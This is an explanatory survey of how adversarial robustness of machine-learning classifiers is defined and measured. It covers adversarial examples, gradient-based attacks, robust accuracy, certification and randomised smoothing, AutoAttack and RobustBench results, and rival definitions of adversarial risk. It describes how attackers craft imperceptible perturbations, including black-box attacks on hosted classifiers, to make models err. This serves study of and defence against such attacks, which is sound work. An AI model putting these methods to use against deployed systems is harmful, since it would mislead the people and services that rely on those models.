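# Robustness as the difficulty of finding nearby adversarial inputs: the definition and why it is hard to make precise

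## The informal definition and what it leaves open

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving right answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers usually define this informally, calling a model robust if it is hard to find an input close to a given one on which its answer wrongly changes. An adversarial input, which most of the literature calls an "adversarial example", is one that someone has chosen or altered so that the model gets it wrong. The subject took shape in image recognition and now also covers speech recognition, malware detection and language models.

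In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) gave an early definition of robustness as the ease with which an attacker can find adversarial inputs near the originals. Read literally, this makes a network more robust the easier it is to fool, but they clearly meant the opposite. A year later, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defined a network as robust when adversarial inputs are difficult to find.

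Most of the early work concerns classifiers, which assign each input one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. An image classifier receives each image as a list of numbers. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest change they can record is 1/255 on this scale. A neural network turns the list into one score per label, converts the scores into probabilities (its "confidence") and returns the label with the highest probability.

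### The findings of 2013 and 2014

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it return a wrong label of their choosing. The search worked reliably. For example, they altered photographs of various subjects so that AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled them all "ostrich", even though the photographs looked unchanged to a person.

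They also found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different design or different training images, so the fault was very unlikely to come from a quirk of one training run. The network got 0% of the adversarial images right, compared with 51% of images under heavy random noise, even though the adversarial changes were smaller than the noise.

The picture that made the subject famous appeared a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern that looks like coloured static. The network labelled the pattern alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence, and the photograph with the pattern added "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. The pattern changed each number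 in the image by at most 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, so the two photographs look the same to a person.

### Measuring a change, and searching for one

The perturbation, meaning the change made to the starting input, is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each number in the image. To judge whether it is small, we need a single number for its size. This is usually an ℓp norm, which raises the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adds the results, and takes the p-th root of the sum. Setting p = 2 gives ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line length, which Szegedy and colleagues used. As p grows without limit, the norm approaches the largest absolute value in the list. This limit is called ℓ∞, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to measure the change to the panda image. A perturbation can change every pixel and still be small under ℓ∞, as long as it changes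 each one only slightly. Another measure, ℓ0, counts how many entries have changed at all, and is called a norm although it technically isn't one. For any of these measures, the radius ε is the largest perturbation size at which the altered input still counts as close.

Attackers follow the gradient because trying changes at random would take too long. Engineers train a network by calculating how a slight change in each weight would affect its error, then adjusting the weights to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and instead calculates, for every number in the image, whether raising it would increase the error and how steeply. This list of slopes is the gradient. The attacker changes the image slightly in the directions that increase the error, recalculates the slopes for the new image and repeats, trimming any change that exceeds the radius. The method behind the panda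 example takes a single step, moving every number by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope.

The calculation requires the network's weights. An attacker who has the weights and the network's design has white-box access, while an attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. The blog post *When DNNs go wrong* (2017) describes successful black-box attacks on classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, in which the attackers saw only the predicted class. An attacker can do this by training a substitute network and finding adversarial inputs for it, which often fool the original too. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner called full access a realistic assumption as well as a cautious one. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the American standards institute, still lists white-box and black-box attacks under separate headings.

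### A worked example

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in an image by a weight and adds the results and a constant to get a score. It answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1 and a photograph of a cat scores 30. How far is the photograph from the decision boundary, the set of images that score exactly 0?

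In ℓ∞, let every number move by at most δ. The best the attacker can do is to lower each number whose weight is +1 by δ and raise each number whose weight is −1 by δ. Each of these moves takes δ off the score and no permitted move takes off more, so the total loss is 3,072 × δ. The score reaches 0 when δ = 30/3072, or about 0.0098, which is about 2.5/255. (In a file that stores only whole steps, moving everything by two steps removes 24 points and leaves a cat; three steps remove 36 and produce a dog.)

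In ℓ2, the shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it. Its length is the score divided by the ℓ2 norm of the weights, so here the distance is 30/√3072, or about 0.54. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general formulas for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For ℓ∞, the distance is the score divided by the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values.

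Because all the weights here have the same size, both calculations give the same altered photograph. Its distance from the original is 0.0098 in ℓ∞ and 0.54 in ℓ2. Unlike miles and kilometres, the two norms have no fixed conversion factor, so the choice of norm can change which of two classifiers counts as more robust. Suppose a second classifier ignores all but 100 of the numbers, gives each of those a weight of +10 or −10, and also scores the photograph at 30. Its weights sum to 1,000 in absolute value and have an ℓ2 length of 100, so its boundary lies 0.03 away in ℓ∞ (about 7.7/255) and 0.30 away in ℓ2. The second classifier is therefore about three times as robust as the first in ℓ∞, but the first is nearly twice as robust as the second in ℓ2.

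The example also shows how a change too faint to see can shift the score so far. Changing each number in the first classifier's input shifts the score by less than a hundredth of a point, but there are 3,072 numbers and all the shifts are in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that with n inputs, weights of average size m and a limit of ε on each change, the attacker can shift the score by ε × m × n. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs even when the limit on each change stays the same. An image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and if the weights and the score stayed as they were, changing each number by about 0.6/255 would be enough. Random noise has far less effect because the shifts it causes mostly cancel out. If each number in the small photograph moves up or down by 0.0098 at random, the score typically shifts by about half a point,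 compared with 30 points for the aimed change.

Real linear classifiers behave this way too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images altered at a radius of 0.25. They argued more broadly that deep networks fail for the same reason. On this explanation, a network acts much like the cat-and-dog classifier above near any given image, so adversarial inputs fill broad regions that one reaches by going far enough in roughly the right direction. Others had suspected that the networks were too irregular, with adversarial inputs scattered through them in tiny pockets. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that the linear hypothesis appeared to be true.

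Later work has challenged it. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined at the edges, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the pieces that lie between an image and its adversarial version.

The altered image was many pieces away from the original, and the directions picked by the fast one-step method crossed more pieces than random directions did. This rules out exact linearity around an image. But neighbouring pieces could still slope in similar ways, in which case the small changes would add up. The arithmetic still holds for models that really are linear.

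### Which label must not change?

The phrase "its answer wrongly changes" combines two requirements. The model label, the answer the model gives, should stay the same. The true label, the correct answer for the input, must also stay the same, because otherwise the model would be right to change its answer. Anyone who looks at the two pandas can see that the true label hasn't changed. Written definitions often mention only one of the labels.

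Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define robustness at an image as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's label. This definition doesn't use the true label, so a small change that corrects a misclassified image counts as a successful attack. Carlini and Wagner instead compare the model's answer on the altered image with the true label of the original image, so an image that the network already gets wrong needs no alteration. They point out that if a classifier is 80% accurate, the easiest attack requires no change in 20% of cases. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) mentions in a footnote that some authors also require the true label to be the same before and after the change.

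These versions nearly always agree for a perturbation as faint as the panda's. They disagree when the radius is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, because a model that still answers "3" has kept its label but is wrong. Even a perfect classifier has to switch labels somewhere, so requiring its answer to stay the same within the radius would force it to make errors on images right beside that border.

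### Five open points

Measuring robustness first requires specifying the starting input, the set of allowed inputs, what counts as close, who or what decides the true label, and the searcher's effort and skill.

The starting input is usually an image from a test set. Carlini and Wagner call an input "natural" if nobody made it with ill intent. But a model has a different margin at every image, so one must decide how to combine the margins. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take an average, which can hide a minority of very fragile images. Robust accuracy is instead the share of test images on which the model's answer stays correct. Some failures have no starting input. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and in 98.35% of cases it assigned more than half its confidence to some digit. The informal definition does not cover this case because nobody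 had altered an image, though Goodfellow later adopted a broader definition that needs no starting image.

The allowed set contains every input that the attacker may use. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) uses a function U that assigns each input x a set U(x), which can contain anything. Researchers far more often use all inputs within a radius ε of x. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) still gives this as its example, with the word "close" in quotation marks. This choice suits images better than many other kinds of input. For example, someone who disguises a malicious program has to keep it malicious, and a limit on distance can't express that condition.

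Closeness is supposed to mean that people would not notice the difference. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that "visually indistinguishable" depends on human perception and is hard to define rigorously, so researchers use ℓ∞ distance instead, even though ℓp distances do not measure similarity adequately. The choice of radius needs a separate justification. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a sensible classifier should not respond to differences below 1/255, because a camera discards them. This is a good argument for a radius of 1/255, but it does not justify a larger one, such as the 2.5/255 in the worked example. They used 0.25 for handwritten digits because each pixel in those images is essentially ink or no ink and people could still read the altered digits.

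In most experiments, nobody looks at the altered image to judge its true label. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that such a small change could not alter what the picture shows. In describing how to train a network on adversarial inputs, Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that a rule replaces the human labeller and copies the label from the nearby original. Copying is safe over short distances, but how short depends on the image, and the rule cannot detect when the distance is too great.

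The informal definition also leaves open which search method to use. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used two methods to estimate the smallest successful perturbation for GoogLeNet, expressed as a fraction of the length of the image. Their method gave 0.0019, while the fast one-step method gave 0.047, about 25 times as much. Part of the gap arises because the fast method is designed for speed and for ℓ∞, while the comparison used ℓ2, but someone using only the fast method would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) raises the related worry that a network may learn to withstand one search algorithm while another finds as many adversarial inputs as before. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) observes that a network's intrinsic robustness should not, in principle, depend on the method of attack.

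The informal definition doesn't specify what "hard to find" means. Carlini and Wagner call a network robust when adversarial inputs are difficult to find, and then measure robustness as the distance to the nearest one. In the cat-and-dog example, that distance is 0.54 for every attacker, but the effort differs. An attacker who knows the weights can find the boundary with one division, while one who can only send in photographs has to search for it. A network could even have adversarial inputs right beside every image that no practical search would find, which would make it robust when measured by effort but fragile when measured by distance.

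## Robustness as the absence of label changes within a fixed distance

The most common way to make the definition exact is to fix a norm and a radius, allow every input within that radius of a test image, and require the right answer on all of them. For a classifier f and a set of N test images x with true labels y, robust accuracy at radius ε is

RA(ε) = (number of test images for which f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε) / N

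The model must classify every image in the allowed set correctly, so a single error means the original image doesn't count toward robust accuracy. The allowed set includes the original image, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, which is RA(0). The formula also assigns the original image's label y to every image in the set, however large ε is.

The alternative is the minimum distance, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used:

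d(x) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

In the cat-and-dog example, d(x) was 0.0098 in ℓ∞. An image counts towards RA(ε) exactly when the model labels it correctly and d(x) is greater than ε, so robust accuracy falls as the radius grows. If misclassified images count as distance zero, the average minimum distance is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against radius. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is the height of that curve at that radius.

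Robust accuracy at a fixed radius can rank two models in the opposite order from average minimum distance, which is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against radius. Suppose models A and B both classify the same four images correctly. The minimum distances, in units of 1/255, are 10, 10, 10 and 2 for A, and 40, 6, 6 and 6 for B. At a radius of 8/255, A has a robust accuracy of 75% and B only 25%, but B's average distance is 14.5 and A's is 8. At a radius of 5/255, B also has the higher robust accuracy, 100% to A's 75%.

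Which of two real networks is more robust can also depend on the radius. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, attacked a small CIFAR-10 network at sixteen radii, with and without a modification meant to make it more robust. With the stronger of two settings, the modified network was less accurate under attack than the original at 1/255 (79.60% against 81.10%) but more accurate at 8/255 (51.36% against 49.12%). The order changed between 4/255 and 5/255.

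### One input or all inputs

A model is locally robust at an input v if it gives every x within ε of v the same label as v. It is globally robust if this holds at every possible v. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) state both conditions in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* and argue that both are problematic.

If every point on a straight line between two inputs is also a possible input, a model can satisfy the global version only by giving every input the same label. When a model labels two inputs differently, and we move from one to the other in a straight line in steps no longer than ε, the label must change between two consecutive points. Those points are within ε of each other, so the model is not globally robust. A model that gives every input the same label is robust at every radius, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, because the ten classes are equally common.

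Izza and Marques-Silva use a tiny classifier as a running example. It takes one number and returns 1 if 0.93198992 times that number is at least 0.64735516, which puts the boundary at about 0.695. It correctly labels its five training points, 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. At a radius of 0.1, it is locally robust at all of them except 0.7, which is about 0.005 from the boundary. It is not globally robust at any radius, because two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

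Reluplex, a verification program, weakens the global condition by permitting small differences in the model's predicted values between neighbouring inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva object that a small difference in values can still change the predicted class. Robust accuracy avoids the global condition by checking local robustness only at the test images, against their true labels. It describes other inputs only to the extent that the test set is representative of them.

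### Bounds from both sides

Researchers cannot test every input within the radius, so they bound robust accuracy from two sides. A successful attack finds an adversarial input, which proves that d(x) is no larger than the perturbation used. A certificate proves that the allowed set contains no adversarial input, so d(x) is larger than ε. Suppose that attacks succeed on 3,000 of 10,000 test images and certificates cover 4,500 others. Robust accuracy then lies between 45% and 70%, because the remaining 2,500 images were neither successfully attacked nor certified.

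Closing the gap exactly is computationally hard. Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper Reluplex that verifying even simple properties of networks with ReLU neurons, a common type that passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, is NP-complete. This puts it in a large class of equally hard problems for which no known method is fast in every case. If we knew which neurons were passing values on, the network would reduce to a linear function and the distance would be nearly as easy to find as in the cat-and-dog example. But a perturbation can switch neurons on or off, and 50 neurons that can switch have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a thousand trillion. Exact solvers rule out many combinations at once, but no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

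Most certificates therefore rely on a conservative simplification of the network. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* builds on one by Wong and Kolter (2018), which replaces each neuron's bent line with a triangle that contains it. For example, if a neuron's input can range from −1 to 1, then at an input of 0 the real neuron outputs 0, while the triangle permits anything from 0 to 0.5. The simplified network can thus produce every output that the real one can, and some others. For each wrong label, a linear program, which computers can solve quickly, finds the smallest lead that the true label's score could have over that label's score in the simplified network. If all these leads are positive, no perturbation within the radius changes the real network's answer.

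A negative lead is inconclusive, since it may come from an output that the real network never produces. The slack also builds up from layer to layer. In the worst case, the computation the method requires grows with the square of the network's size, and the original version suited only small networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain certificates without analysing the inside of the network at all. They build a new classifier out of the old one. Given an image x, it adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image, asks the original network for a label, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label. If the top label comes up with probability p, and p is above one half, the new classifier's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

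R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. The radius drops to 0.64 at p = 0.9 and to 0.13 at p = 0.6.

The proof starts from the cloud of noisy copies around x. An attacker who moves the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud by r, and the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. If the top label has probability p in the old cloud, its probability falls most when a flat boundary at right angles to the move separates it from the other labels, with the top label on the side that the cloud is leaving. In that case, its probability after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), the radius in the formula.

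A linear classifier actually has the worst-case arrangement, so the certificate should be exact. The cat photograph scored 30. Adding noise with σ = 0.5 to each of the 3,072 numbers gives the score a standard deviation of 0.5 × √3072, or 27.7, so the noisy copies get the label "cat" with probability Φ(30/27.7), about 0.86. The formula then gives a radius of 0.54, which equals the true distance to the boundary. For a deep network, the true distance can be much larger than the certificate.

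The certificate applies to the new classifier, not the original network, and accuracy falls because the network has to classify very noisy images. The probability p also has to be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the strongest possible claim at 99.9% confidence is that p is at least 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ however robust the classifier is.

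The certified radius is also measured in ℓ2, and it converts to a small ℓ∞ radius. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, so the certificate of 1.16 only covers ℓ∞ changes up to a little over 5/255. To reach 8/255 with σ = 0.5, about 99.97% of the noisy copies would have to get the same label.

Izza and Marques-Silva call efforts at certification "necessarily futile". They take Cohen and colleagues' definition, on which a classifier is certifiably robust if one can easily obtain a guarantee for any input, and read it as global robustness at a fixed ε. This reading seems to miss that the radius certified by randomised smoothing depends on the input. The radius shrinks to zero as p approaches one half, so two points just either side of a boundary get very small certificates. The objection does hold against anyone who promises the same radius for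 all inputs.

### Madry's objective, AutoAttack and RobustBench

Certificates at 8/255 remain weak for large image classifiers, and most published figures come from the attack side. So do most of the defended models. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the fixed-radius definition into a training objective:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum, over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

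Here θ is the network's weights, and the loss L measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct label. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst perturbation within the radius, and the outer minimization searches for weights that make this loss small. Since nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, training uses the worst perturbation that a short gradient search finds. This method is called adversarial training, and the leading entries on today's leaderboard use methods derived from it.

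Robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack overestimates it. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a common test. It runs four attacks with no settings to tune: two that follow the gradients of different measures of error, one that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and one that uses only the model's outputs. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail.

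RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended models with AutoAttack. Its maintainers explain that more than 2,000 papers had appeared on the subject, but it was still unclear which defences worked. In a late 2020 version of the CIFAR-10 table, for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, an undefended network had an ordinary accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Madry's network had an ordinary accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The highest robust accuracy was 65.87%, and three published defences scored below 1%. When a model's own developers had found a slightly stronger attack than AutoAttack, the table showed their lower figure, which is correct because accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

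A standard attack can't anticipate every defence. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, concede that adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence, are valuable, but say that they take a great deal of time and are hard to standardise. They argue that a fixed attack is accurate enough if the leaderboard restricts which models it accepts. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, so that defences do not become over-fitted to AutoAttack.

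*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255 is 75.28%. The same model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, about six points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.5%. Across all 98 models in this part of the leaderboard, average accuracy is 87.49% on unaltered images and 53.44% under attack.

### The scaling-law study of 2024 and what followed

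The previous record came from a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why such a small, old problem was still unsolved and whether more computing power would settle it. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, and fitted curves of the form

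loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are constants that they estimated. (Two of the constants also varied with the quality of the artificial images.) The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E stays however large both become.

A network sized according to the curves beat the previous leader by about a point with the same training budget and less than a third of the weights, and a larger one set a record of 73.71% under AutoAttack. But the curves also predicted a plateau near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with more than 10²¹ for the record model. The team estimated that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. The details of an extrapolation across so many orders of magnitude deserve little trust,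 but the broad conclusion that scale alone was impractical doesn't depend on them.

The plateau may exist because people also mislabel some of the altered images. The team took the 2,629 altered images that their best model got wrong and had them labelled by three people and by GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Assuming that the people and GPT-4 would have labelled the other 7,371 altered images correctly, the people's average accuracy over the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau, and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

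The team then counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images no longer clearly matched their labels. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had in effect produced a picture of something else. Without the 727 images, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

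The human figures are rough. All three people belonged to the research team, and the images they judged had fooled a network but were not designed to fool people. The 90.46% is an upper estimate because of the assumption about the other 7,371 images. Even so, the team only needed to show that some images change their meaning within 8/255, which anyone can check by looking at them. A perfect score on this benchmark would therefore require giving answers that people consider wrong.

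Progress since then has been slow. Two months after the study appeared, Amini and colleagues modified its best network and raised the score from 73.71% to 75.28%, which is still the highest. Their method, MeanSparse, averages each group of the network's internal values over the training images, then replaces any value close to its group's average with that average. A perturbation that only shifts such values slightly then has no effect.

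The replacement also flattens the gradient that attacks rely on, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the gain might come from weakening the attack rather than making the network more robust. They tested this on a smaller network. Under a standard gradient attack, the original version scored 51.56% and the modified version 55.50%, and an attack adapted to the defence lowered the modified version's score only to 55.26%. The modified version was also more robust against an attack that uses no gradients. This is decent evidence that the method improves robustness, but they did not run the adaptive test on the record-holding network, which leads its predecessor by only 1.57 points.

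*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports a higher figure that is not on the leaderboard. Wang replaced the final step of Bartoldson's network and measured 76.4%, against 74.1% for the original under the same tests. Ordinary accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The new final step compares each image with averages computed partly from the other images in the same batch, so the answer for one image can depend on the others. Wang recognises that this defeats standard gradient attacks and designed a special protocol in response. Until others have attacked the model, the 76.4% is less reliable than the leaderboard figures.

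### The case for the measure

People who use the fixed-radius definition mostly accept that it is narrow, but argue that it makes claims comparable and checkable. Two laboratories that agree on a test set, a norm and a radius are measuring the same quantity, and either can refute the other's claim by producing one altered image. Anyone can verify the size of the change and the resulting label in seconds. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* defends work on this simple case in the hope that the results will later carry over to more realistic ones. RobustBench's maintainers add that models trained for this kind of robustness have also proved useful for other purposes, such as transfer learning (reusing a network for a new task) and resisting kinds of perturbation absent from their training.

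They can also argue that doing well on the measure is necessary for robustness, though not sufficient. A real attacker may be able to rotate a picture, cover part of it or submit a different one. If the attacker's options include all the small pixel changes, a model that fails on those changes also fails against the attacker, but a model that withstands them may still fail against the attacker's other options. The argument is sound as long as the true label stays the same throughout the radius. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 it mostly does, but for Bartoldson's 727 images, about 7% of the test set, a changed answer may not be an error.

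Robust accuracy depends only on whether an adversarial input exists within the radius, not on how hard it is to find. If the only adversarial inputs near a photograph are too rare for AutoAttack to find, that photograph counts as correct in the published score but not under the formula for robust accuracy.

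## Robustness as correct answers near the input, judged by the true label

Robust accuracy compares every answer in the allowed set with the label of the starting input, so it can count a correct answer as a failure. On a rival view, an altered input is adversarial only if the model's answer to it is wrong. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, describes a bank whose software rejects a loan application. The software would have accepted the applicant if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one loan fewer, and that answer would presumably be right. It would also have accepted her if she had claimed two more pets than she has, but that answer would be a mistake. The same mathematical search can find either change, because it only looks for a nearby input with a different answer.

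### Three definitions

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare the model's answer with. Write h(x) for the model label, c(x) for the true label, and x′ for an altered input within distance r of x. Then x′ is adversarial if

- prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x)
- corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x)
- error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′)

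Under each definition, the risk at radius r is the probability that a random starting input has at least one adversarial input within r. For the error region, this is

Risk(r) = Pr over x [ h(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r ]

Robustness is the average distance from a starting input to its nearest adversarial input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the minimum distance needed to change the model's prediction. Robust accuracy is one minus the corrupted-instance risk.

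All three definitions agree if the model is right about the starting input and the true label is the same everywhere within the radius, since h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are then equal. Diochnos and colleagues think both assumptions are reasonable for faint changes to photographs, but not in general. They use the error region definition as their default.

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues make the same distinction, but call the corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball" and the error-region risk "exact in the ball". They also prefer the error-region risk, because they think an attacker's power should come from making the model and the truth disagree. In a later thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), Gourdeau notes that researchers have studied the error-region risk much less than the corrupted-instance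 risk.

### A worked example

Suppose each input is a single number x, and its true label is 1 if x is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. With a starting input of 0.3 and a radius of 0.4, the allowed set runs from −0.1 to 0.7.

A perfect classifier answers 1 at the starting input, 0.3, and 0 at −0.1. It fails the prediction-change definition because its answer changes, and the corrupted-instance definition because its answer at −0.1 differs from the true label at 0.3. A classifier that always answers 1 passes both, although it is wrong at −0.1. Under the error-region definition, the perfect classifier passes and the constant one fails.

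Some researchers require an adversarial answer to differ from both c(x) and c(x′). The perfect classifier passes under this stricter condition, but so does the constant one, because its wrong answer at −0.1 is the right answer at 0.3.

A radius below 0.3 would solve the problem for this starting input, though not for one at 0.01. Gourdeau and colleagues give a case in which no radius helps. Each input is a string of bits, and the true label depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping the bit in any one of those positions changes the true label, so a perfect classifier has a robust accuracy of 0% at a radius of one bit.

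### How far apart the definitions can be

Diochnos and colleagues also compared the definitions on a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the true label is 1 only if every bit in some fixed set is 1. The distance between two strings is the number of bits that differ. One of the learning algorithms they tested, FIND-S, starts from the rule "answer 1 only if all 100 bits are 1". It then drops from the rule every bit that is 0 in a training string labelled 1.

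Suppose the true rule involves 20 bits. Only about one string in a million has all 20 set to 1, so a training set of 7,232 strings almost never contains one and the algorithm keeps its initial rule. The resulting model is almost perfectly accurate because the right answer is almost always 0.

An attacker has to set all 100 bits to 1 to make this model answer 1, which takes about 50 changes to a random string. The model's robustness is therefore about 50 under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. But the attacker can cause an error by setting just the 20 relevant bits to 1, because the true label then becomes 1 while the model still answers 0. That takes about 10 changes, so these two definitions overstate the distance to a real error by a factor of five.

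In general, if the model's rule has |h| bits and the true rule has |c|, the prediction-change robustness is |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|), which doesn't depend on the true rule. The error-region robustness is infinite if the two rules are the same, and otherwise lies between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and min(|h|, |c|) + 1. The gap between the two robustness values is large only when the model's rule is much longer than the true one. With a second algorithm, which learns short rules, the three definitions gave similar values for most targets.

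Robustness is still hard to achieve when only real errors count. For random strings of n bits, Diochnos and colleagues prove that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, an attacker who may change about 1.17√n bits (about 117 when n is 10,000) can raise its error to 50%. They acknowledge that the result does not cover distributions like those of real images.

Gourdeau and colleagues identify an obstacle that seems more likely to carry over. Suppose the first two bits of every ordinary input are equal, and the true label equals one of them. A model can classify every ordinary input correctly using either bit, so the training data can't show which one determines the label. If an attacker flips one of the two bits, the two possible rules give different labels, and any answer the model gives is wrong under one of them. For at least one of the rules, the model's error-region risk is therefore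 at least one half, however much training data it had.

### Errors of the opposite kind

A search for changed answers cannot find the constant classifier's error at −0.1, because the true label changes but the model's answer doesn't. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call such cases "invariance-based" adversarial examples. They built an image classifier that can be run backwards. Its final output consists of scores for 1,000 labels plus a large remainder that plays no part in the classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remainder from another and ran the network backwards. This produced a picture that looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network's error rate on ordinary images was 29.5%, similar to that of standard networks of the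 time. A related method had much the same effect on ResNet-152, a conventional network.

These pictures can be any distance from the original. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues point out that the attack becomes trivial if distance is unlimited and only the final label matters, because any 8 that a model mistakes for a 3 would count as an altered 3. They therefore looked for errors inside the radii at which published defences were supposed to be robust.

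The researchers used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which models were robust at large radii. Starting from 100 test images, a program searched for nearby images that people would read as a different digit. In one version it changed as few pixels as possible, and in others it could change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% agreed on the same new digit.

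| Kind of alteration | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (ℓ0) | 55% changed label | – |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel (ℓ∞) | 21% | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel (ℓ∞) | 37% | 88% |

The people all agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% of them agreed on each of the other two, so they were not simply careless. The successful few-pixel alterations changed about 26 of an image's 784 pixels on average.

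Tramèr and colleagues then ran several models on the altered images whose labels had changed. At a radius of 0.3, an undefended network's answers matched the new human labels 33% of the time, while those of a network that Madry and colleagues had trained for that radius never did. The sample is small, but the other defended models also did worse than the undefended one.

A certified model had a proof that at least 87% of its answers on the test set would stay correct at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 program-made images at that radius, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time but the label people gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, even when a 3 has been changed into a 5 and the answer should change too.

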